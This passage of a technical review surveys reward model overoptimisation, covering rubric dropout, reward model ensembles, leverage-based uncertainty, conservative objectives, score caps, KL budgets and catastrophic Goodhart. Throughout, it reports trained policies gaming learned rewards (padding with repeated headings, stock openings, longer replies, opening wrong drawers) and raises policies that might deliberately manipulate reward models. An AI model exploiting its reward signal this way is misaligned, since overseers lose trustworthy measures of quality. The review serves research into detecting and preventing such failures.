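Distance from the starting policy can also differ from distance from the reward model's data. The two were closely related in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the reward models learned from answers that the policy had written. If a reward model was fitted to other systems' answers, the policy may be outside its data before training begins. Engineers can update the data as the policy changes by collecting new labels and refitting the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total.

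### Longer training, worse answers

Overoptimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a general language model grading answers against written criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 other medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded these answers.

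Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score dropped much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, by which point every answer was hitting the length limit.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. The table gives Claude's scores for ordinary training and for training that ignored about half the criteria.

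| Policy size and training | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, ordinary | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion, half ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, ordinary | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 4 billion, half ignored | 28.8% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
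| 1.7 billion, half ignored | 19.8% | 16.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The remedy had little effect on peak scores. It improved the later scores in five of the six comparisons, but every policy still got worse after its peak. Most results come from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Claude's grades could also be wrong. If Claude were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could produce that pattern if they changed along with the policy's answers, so they also examined the answers. Late in ordinary training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports Claude's lower grades.

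Declines also appeared in creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) fitted a 32-billion-parameter gold model to Reddit users' votes on stories, then fitted smaller models to the gold model's choices. During training, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a smaller model picked the better one. Some of the smaller models gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

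The researchers had the gold model compare the policies' stories, then rated the policies from the results on the Elo scale used in chess. Over about 460 training steps, policies trained with models that gave immediate verdicts ended an average of 60 points below their peak, while those trained with models that reasoned first ended an average of 130 points below. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean the gold model would prefer a policy's best version to its final version 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. In one run, a policy fell from 803 to 501, which corresponds to a preference rate of 85%.

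Real quality sometimes peaked earlier in training for larger policies. When the verdicts came from a model that reasoned before judging, quality peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one, and near the end of training for smaller ones. Gao and colleagues had found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

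### Would people agree with the gold model?

A gold model is itself a learned reward model, and its scores can be odd. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the top answer was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000, it was a muddled answer about potholes, which got 0.55, so a graph of the gold score would show an improvement.

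Raychev and colleagues report similar warning signs. Their gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its choices with people's on pairs of machine-written stories. In one group of highly rated stories, 94% had the same opening line. The researchers also had a different language model compare stories within two pairs of policies, each with one policy trained with immediate verdicts and one with reasoning. The gold model had rated the immediate-verdict policy higher in both pairs, but the second model chose that policy's stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, little better than chance.

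The small reward models can share the gold model's errors because they learn from its labels and, in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, also come from the same family of language models. If both overrate a habit such as a stock opening, optimisation will make it more common and raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Real quality could therefore begin to fall before the gold score does.

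### A rising average can hide a growing failure

The gold standard in Luo and colleagues' robot experiments was much more reliable, because the simulator recorded which drawer had opened. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by about 11, so a graph of success alone would show steady improvement.

Whether the robot improved overall depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If each success counts as +1 and each wrong drawer as −1, the average score per attempt fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.024. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the average to about 0.15.

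The problem also occurred with another reward model, RoboReward-8B. Training against it raised success by 6 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 12. The researchers also trained a different starting policy against Robometer and compared its attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both already more common at the first checkpoint the researchers evaluated, so stopping earlier would have given up some of the improvement too.

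Luo and colleagues largely fixed the problem by changing the images Robometer scored. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2. The method worked because they knew which kind of failure to look for.

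### Judging answers from stronger policies

As a policy improves, its reward model has to judge answers that are better than those it learned from. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied a similar problem with 15 language models. Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged whether the models' answers were correct. Judges recognised correct answers from strong and weak models at similar rates, but they missed a much larger share of the strong models' mistakes.

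Suppose a judge always accepts 90% of correct answers. A weak policy is wrong 60% of the time, and the judge rejects 80% of its mistakes, so 12% of all its answers are wrong but still rewarded. A stronger policy is wrong only 30% of the time, but the judge rejects just half of its mistakes, so rewarded mistakes rise to 15% of all answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong still falls, from 25% to 19%. But training now rewards half of the policy's mistakes, up from 20%, so it does less to remove them.

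Zhou and colleagues used general language models as judges. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tested reward models trained to check each step of a mathematical solution. They collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps.

In one test, the judges had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there was none. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading reward model of this kind, scored 37.3 out of 100 on the new benchmark, compared with 78.3 on an older one that used solutions by weaker models. When it had to mark every step as right or wrong, its balanced accuracy, which weights correct and incorrect steps equally, was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker judges tended to accept almost every step.

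The new benchmark also has harder problems, most of which require a proof instead of a single answer that is easy to check. Pandit and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from the stronger policies, though Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that part of it does. Neither study ran the more direct experiment of fitting a reward model to weak policies' answers, then testing it on strong policies' answers to the same questions.

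Some judges could still check the new solutions. GPT-5 judged individual steps with 87% balanced accuracy, although it had generated some of the solutions itself. An engineer could use a stronger judge, but would have to keep replacing it as the policy improved.

### Runs without a decline

Quality doesn't always fall during an experiment. In the story-writing experiments, two of Raychev and colleagues' six best combinations of policy and reward model reached their highest gold rating at the last recorded step, though they might still have declined with further training. In one set of runs, loosening the constraint that kept the policy close to its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest.

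*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides stronger evidence, because its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The researchers had calibrated the reward on answers by four other language models and never adjusted it to the policy they were training. The policy's answers grew longer, but the added length earned no extra reward. But the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found mistakes the reward model missed.

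None of these experiments tested a policy that was better than the best people at its task. At its best, the medical policy met less than a third of the physicians' criteria, by Claude's count, and the robot trained against Robometer opened the right drawer in about a quarter of its attempts. People could have demonstrated better behaviour in both cases, so the measured peaks don't show how far optimisation could go beyond the best demonstration. Gao and colleagues add that their formulas may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and the policies they tested were not capable of this.

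## Can the range in which a reward model is valid be estimated?

Outside an experiment, engineers have no gold model for detecting when real quality starts to fall. They would like to know in advance which behaviour a reward model can score reliably, so that they can keep the policy within that range or lower the scores of everything outside it. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the range, most of which reduce overoptimisation in tests. In two studies, the estimate also tracked the reward model's errors on replies that a policy generated during training. But these methods can miss errors that all the data and features share, and none yet provides an equivalent of the area of applicability that ecologists calculate.

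### Leverage inside a neural network

A chatbot's reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The language model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called features, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the features stay fixed, fitting the weights to human comparisons is a logistic regression on the difference between two replies' features. Leverage can then be calculated in almost the same way as before, with the features in place of the robot's speed.

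Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the theory for a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. From n comparisons, they calculate

Σ = (1/n) × the sum of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)′

where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two replies in each comparison. This matrix does the job of X′X in ordinary regression. They then replace the fitted score with a lower bound:

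lower bound = (φ − v)′θ̂ − c × √[(φ − v)′(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)]

The first term is the score under the fitted weights θ̂, relative to a reference point v. The square root is the leverage formula again, c sets how cautious the bound is, and the small number λ keeps the matrix invertible. Zhu and colleagues compute this lower bound from a policy's average features and choose the policy with the highest one, an approach called pessimism.

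The formula needs a reference point, v, because comparisons reveal only differences in score. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the weight on the first feature, so the uncertainty about the first action's score grows without limit as λ shrinks. If v is set to the second action's features, the same calculation gives at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v.

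They also construct a problem with four actions in which the ordinary fit fails. No matter how many comparisons are used, the action it rates highest falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average. With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, because the lower bound reduces the ratings of actions that the comparisons rarely cover.

Their guarantee limits how far the pessimistic policy can fall short of any other policy, including the best one, and the limit is tighter when the data cover that other policy's features well. The pessimistic policy therefore competes well with policies whose features the data cover, but it may fall far short of an excellent policy with unfamiliar features.

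The choice of c matters a great deal. For the robot's dial, the lower bound is 2 + 6x − c × √leverage.

| c | Speed with the highest lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 18 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 24 |
| 21 | 5 | 25 |
| 25 | 4 | 24 |
| 30 | 3 | 21 |

The first row corresponds to the usual 95% confidence interval, which would send the robot to full speed. Far from the data, the square root of the leverage and the line's prediction both grow in proportion to distance. The penalty can therefore overtake the prediction only if c is above 6 × √10, or about 19, and nothing in the five demonstrations indicates that number.

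### Does leverage track real errors?

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, applied leverage to a working reward model. If e is a reply's list of features, their uncertainty estimate is

U = b × √(e′M⁻¹e)

where M is λI plus the sum of ee′ over all replies in the training data. An engineer inverts M once, before training the policy. With 4,096 features, each new reply then needs about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible next to running a network with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most U plus a constant. But the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant has no stated size.

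They tested the estimate, U, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Every 10 steps of policy training, they recorded the policy's replies and compared U with the gap between the two models' scores. U rose as the gap widened, both for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries, and using five models didn't help.

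This is direct evidence that leverage can signal overoptimisation. However, U and the gap both tend to rise as training continues, as would a count of training steps, so the result is weaker evidence that U can identify the worst-scored replies at a given point in training.

Zhang and colleagues' matrix, M, also differs from Zhu and colleagues' Σ in that it adds up the features of individual replies instead of the differences between them. This could hide gaps in the comparisons. Suppose the two replies in every comparison are equally long, but length varies from one comparison to the next. Length would look well covered in M, although no comparison shows whether people prefer longer replies. A policy could then write longer and longer replies while the penalty rose only slowly. Σ would reveal the gap because it would contain no variation in length.

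To use the estimate, Zhang and colleagues train the policy against the worst set of weights within a confidence region. This is less cautious than penalising each reply separately. Suppose an uncertain weight lies between −1 and 1, and a high value raises one reply's score as much as it lowers another's. Separate penalties would lower both scores by 1. But no single value can lower both scores, so their average is certain. The method also rewards the policy for beating a set of reference replies.

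The researchers used GPT-4 and human labels to compare the resulting summaries with those from standard training. The new method won 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. When standard training also used the reference replies, the new method won 55% and lost 39%, so much of its initial advantage may have come from those replies. For dialogue, where the reference replies varied in quality, the new method won 31% of comparisons against standard training, lost 20%, and tied the rest.

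### Disagreement between reward models

Earlier work estimated uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five models to the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a policy can write either of these replies:

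| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.8, 3, 3, 3, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Odd | 1, 2, 5, 6, 6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The average favours the odd reply, while the two cautious rules favour the familiar one.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the standard and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples per prompt showed no decline under either cautious rule, but it did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

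These five models all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but two with different pretraining chose different replies from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same replies, so their agreement was weak evidence that a score was right.

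Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to select it, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. But pretraining five language models is expensive, and the members of even these ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of the replies in the dialogue data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

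Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies, but underestimate it far from the data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The robot's dial has this problem too. Five straight lines fitted to slightly different measurements would have different slopes, but all of them would keep rising up to speed 10.

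Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that share one network among several final layers, train small add-ons, or average the parameters of several reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten final layers on a shared 2-billion-parameter network and found that their scores differed by more than a constant, so there is disagreement to measure. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a shared network hides much of the real uncertainty.

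### Is there a best estimator?

Recent comparisons haven't found one method that works best in every setting. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives every reply an interval of plausible rewards and counts a prediction about which of two replies is better as confident if their intervals don't overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones. The choice of method mattered less than the size of the reward model and the network it started from, and most earlier work could have done better by starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling. But these scores come from labelled pairs of replies, so they don't show how the intervals behave once a policy starts searching for high rewards.

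*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead measures errors on the half of replies with the lowest estimated uncertainty. It tests ensembles, random dropout of parts of the network, and conformal intervals, whose width comes from errors on held-out examples. These methods generally did better than picking replies at random, but their results were inconsistent across three datasets. The paper's own method did best, as new methods often do in their own tests.

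The labels may be part of the problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that standard training gives a reply the same label whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. The reward model therefore never learns which comparisons were close. The paper recommends recording the strength of each preference and using a loss that preserves it. It adds that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it.

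### Staying with supported replies

Another approach is to estimate which replies could have come from the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the training replies. A reply counts as supported if every token in it has a probability above zero, given the text before it. In practice, an engineer has to choose a small cut-off instead, because such a network rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

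To test whether support predicts accuracy, the researchers collected replies from throughout policy training and paired each with the starting policy's reply to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported replies, about the same as its held-out accuracy, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported replies. Unsupported replies became more common as training went on, so some of this drop may reflect how far the policy had already been optimised towards the reward model's errors.

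During policy training, the method gives any unsupported token the lowest value that any continuation could have, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens even when the reward model would score the finished reply highly. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. A KL penalty restricts the policy differently. For example, if the starting policy rarely writes short replies but the reward model was trained on thousands of them, a KL penalty discourages short replies, while the support rule allows them.

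With reward models of three sizes, the policy's gold score kept rising under the support rule, but it eventually fell under most of the other methods, including ensembles of four reward models. Policies could also move further from the starting policy in KL divergence before any harm appeared. The second output adds very little memory or computation.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model is more consistent than people, and that a completely new prompt may have no supported reply. The rule also doesn't limit how often a policy repeats a habit. Lists appeared in about 8% of Eisenstein and colleagues' data, so they would presumably count as supported even if a policy used them in half its replies.

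### Training the model to expect less

All the methods so far leave the reward model's scores alone and correct them afterwards. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the caution into the model. Their subject is design problems, such as finding a protein that glows brightly, where the only information is a fixed set of past experiments. During training, they start from designs in the data and take 50 steps in whichever direction raises the model's current prediction. They then minimise

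½ × average squared error + α × (average prediction at the end points − average prediction on the data)

The second term pushes down the predictions that an optimiser would exploit. For the robot, suppose each search ends one unit above its starting speed and α is 4. The fitted line changes from 2 + 6x to 6 + 4x. The end points are speeds 1 to 5, where the average prediction is now 18 and the average true reward is 19, so the line underestimates the reward on average. But it still predicts 26 at speed 5, which is 1 too high, and it predicts 46 at speed 10.

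Trabucco and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. It shows that, under certain smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than the average true value. It gives no guarantee as strong for individual designs or for points further away. Trabucco and colleagues therefore let the final optimiser take only as many steps as the searches took in training. But α can also be too large. In the robot's case, an α of 12 would make the line flat, and nothing would move the optimiser away from the best demonstration.

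Across seven design tasks, including robot shapes, DNA sequences and superconducting materials, the conservative method averaged 0.985 on a scale that makes the tasks comparable. Optimising the average of an ensemble averaged 0.852, and optimising one ordinary model averaged 0.750. Optimising the ordinary model worked especially badly for the body of a four-legged robot, where it scored 0.293 and the best design in the data scored 0.565. Although it is cautious, the conservative method beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks.

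The conservative model didn't always do better, though. For short DNA sequences, it scored 0.945 and the ordinary model scored 0.977. Each score is the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs. This measure suits a laboratory that can test 128 proteins and keep the best one, but it is less suited to a chatbot, whose user sees whichever reply the policy writes.

### Building an area of applicability for rewards

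Unlike most of these methods, Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability ties the boundary to a measured error. An engineer could build something similar for a reward model from parts that researchers have mostly tested separately.

| Step | Species map | Reward model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose features | Climate and terrain | The network's last-layer features | Tested by Zhang and colleagues |
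| Weight them | Importance in the fitted model | Weights in the reward layer | Proposal |
| Measure distance | To the nearest record | Leverage, or distance to the nearest labelled reply | Leverage tested; nearest reply a proposal |
| Choose test cases | Folds that match the map | Labelled replies from successive stages of policy training | Accuracy measured by Dai and colleagues, but not used to set a distance |
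| Set the cut-off | 95th percentile of distances between folds | Largest distance with acceptable accuracy | Proposal |
| Act beyond it | Discard the prediction | Lower the reward or the value | Tested by both |

The engineer would sort the test replies into bands by distance and measure the reward model's accuracy in each. Suppose the accuracies in five equal bands, from nearest to farthest, are 78%, 76%, 73%, 66% and 57%. An engineer who wants at least 70% accuracy should use the model only in the first three bands. The average over all five is 70%, so an engineer who looked only at the average would accept them all. An optimiser may well end up in the farthest band it can reach, so the accuracy there matters more than the average.

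Measuring an accuracy of 70% in one band with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 525 labelled comparisons, so five bands would need roughly 2,600. As the policy changes, the engineer could reuse old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of reply that the policy now produces more often. If one kind made up 10% of the labelled replies and now makes up 40% of the policy's, each labelled example of it would get a weight of four. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such weights to refit the reward model. Reweighting can't help with a kind of reply that never appeared in the labelled data.

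Weighting the features could make the distance ignore a feature that barely varied in the comparisons, which is the same risk as in ecology. Leverage without these weights instead classifies any large change in such a feature as unfamiliar.

### What the boundary would miss

Every distance of this kind depends on the network's features. If a true reply and a false one have the same features, they get the same score and the same estimated uncertainty. In the robot's case, suppose the network recorded every speed above 4 as 4. Full speed would then have a leverage of 0.6, the same as the fastest demonstration, and no cut-off could exclude full speed without also excluding that demonstration. Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar criticism of the methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, whose uncertainty estimates account for the limited number of comparisons but not for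 which features pretraining happened to provide.

A reply close to the data can also get the wrong score. According to Coste and colleagues, people who compare chatbot replies typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. Even on supported replies, Dai and colleagues' reward model disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. Robometer's trouble with wrong drawers also arose close to the data. The starting policy already tried wrong drawers, so a boundary drawn around its behaviour would have included those attempts. Only labels that separate them from the rest would have exposed the problem.

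Conversely, a strict boundary can rule out real improvements. For the robot's dial, staying at speed 4 gives up only 1 point of reward. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the loss could have been far larger. The T-REX player got its high score there from a trick that no demonstration showed, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour might well have prevented the player from learning it. The simulated arm's fast spin was just as unfamiliar, but useless. Distance from the data would flag both behaviours, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had the true scores.

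## How can training pass the demonstrated range with fewer unchecked predictions?

An engineer who can't estimate where a reward model goes wrong can still limit how much training depends on the model. The simplest way is to stop rewarding scores above some level. Engineers can also restrict how far the policy moves between checks, or measure results directly where possible. Each limit can prevent some improvement, and the robot's dial shows how much.

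### Capping the score

Suppose the robot's engineers cap the predicted reward at 26, the line's prediction for speed 4. As with the clamping that ecologists use, every speed from 4 upwards scores the same, including speed 5, where the true reward peaks. An optimiser that picks at random among the whole-number speeds from 4 to 10 earns 17 on average, well below the best demonstration's 24. The engineers therefore need a second rule, such as preferring the tied speed closest to the demonstrations. The robot then stays at speed 4 and earns 1 point less than it would at speed 5.

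With a cap of 32, the same two rules would select speed 5 and earn the full 25. With a cap of 50, they would select speed 8 and earn 16. The engineers can't tell from the five demonstrations which cap to choose.

A cap can sacrifice much more performance in other tasks. In the Atari game Breakout, the T-REX player scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration. Capping the reward at that demonstration's learned reward would have removed most of the incentive for that improvement. A cap also doesn't affect how the policy reaches the maximum score, so a simulated arm that reaches it by spinning gets the same reward as one that touches its target.

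Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise scores above the target. They start with a human demonstration for each prompt and give the policy's reply a reward of

−(score of the reply − score of the demonstration)²

A reply that scores 1 point above the demonstration is penalized as much as one that scores 1 point below. Tests of this on 7-billion-parameter language models used a 70-billion-parameter model to grade the results from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts.

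| Source of summaries | Reward model's score | Success | Factual accuracy | Naturalness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen demonstrations | 4.14 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Training towards the demonstrations' score | 4.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 138 |
| Maximising the score with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 136 |
| Maximising the score with no penalty | 5.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95 |

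Unrestrained maximisation did no visible harm here, so using the target lowered the learned reward by about 1.5 points with no visible benefit. The grades are too close to the maximum to show whether those points would have meant better summaries. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, unrestrained maximisation reached nearly the highest possible score, but the naturalness grade fell almost to zero, which using the target prevented. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model for summaries was better. An engineer may not know before training how good a reward model is.

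A model can also match a demonstration's score without matching its behaviour. The model trained towards the target score wrote summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, and their length fell to 39 tokens only when the researchers added a second target for length.

The robot's performance also depends on the target its engineers choose. If they aimed for the average predicted reward of their demonstrations, which is 14, the robot would choose speed 2 and earn 16. That is 8 less than in its best demonstration.

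Another option is to clip every reward to a fixed interval. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, warn that clipping can backfire when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading. Suppose a trade gains 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other. Its true average reward is −9.01, but clipping to the same interval raises the average to 0.98.

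### Budgets for distance

A KL penalty restricts the policy without changing the scores. Suppose the robot's starting policy picks speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the ends of the dial, the best policy under a penalty of strength β has the same standard deviation and a mean of 2 + 6/β.

| β | Mean speed | KL divergence | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
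|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 50 | 15 |

The best β in the table is 2. Halving it removes the whole improvement, and tripling it loses 4 of the 9 points available. The predicted reward rises with each row, so the engineers can't use it to choose β.

Engineers choose β by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. For the film reviews, Rita and colleagues got the best grades for success and naturalness with β at 0.1, but the closest match to the demonstrations' scores with β at 0.3. They could not have predicted either value. Early stopping needs only one run, but someone has to measure real quality during it to know when to stop.

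A fixed KL budget also limits real improvement. If the true quality of the starting policy's replies is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with KL divergence K from the starting policy can raise the average by at most √(2K). A budget of 8 allows a gain of at most 4, and doubling that gain would take a budget of 32.

### When a tiny distance allows an enormous score

The same formula limits how far a policy can raise its learned reward if the scores also follow a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that no such limit exists if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Formally, e^(tx) times this probability grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

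Suppose the starting policy's replies score above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises this probability to 10/t but otherwise leaves the proportions of the replies unchanged. The replies that score above t then contribute more than t × 10/t = 10 to the average score.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
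| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes a KL divergence of at least 50 from the starting policy. With heavy tails, a policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence by giving rarer replies with more extreme scores. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one has almost the same average quality. The learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily high with almost no improvement in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

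The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true quality might improve. A model that writes replies of limited length can't strictly have heavy-tailed scores, because it has only finitely many possible replies. The result still matters in practice if some of those replies have enormous scores.

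Capping each reply's score removes the problem. If training caps only the average score, a policy could still reach the cap through a few extreme replies while staying very close to its starting point.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. But real errors probably depend on quality. In an example based on one of theirs, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores replies without error when their quality is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the ordinary replies in between have a standard deviation of 2. More than 99% of the replies that score above 4 are then ordinary ones that the model overrated.

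To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 replies written by a language model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They then searched directly for text with an extreme score. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in that model, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and quality is the likelier cause.

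### Train a little, then ask again

Engineers can extend the range in steps instead of choosing one limit in advance. They train the policy a little, collect human judgements of its new behaviour, refit the reward model and repeat. For the robot, they would try one speed beyond the data, add the result and fit the line again.

| Fastest speed measured | Slope of the refitted line | Prediction one step further | True reward there |
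|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 33.3 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 33 | 21 |

Each prediction is too high by 7 to 12, but the engineers find this out before taking another step. When speed 6 earns less than speed 5, they can return to speed 5, having lost only a point on one trial. Without the checks, the optimiser would go straight to speed 10.

They have to act on the measurements as well as the refitted line, though. The line would keep sloping upwards until they had measured every speed up to 10, because a straight line can't have a peak, however much data it is fitted to. Tien and colleagues' robot arm had a similar problem, and its policies still performed poorly after 50 rounds of fresh comparisons.

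Even small steps can be too large. The simulated humanoid that handled parcels coped with twice the normal speed but mostly failed at 2.5 times.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of relabelling on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of people. After the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 collapsed, and their scores from the larger model turned negative. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

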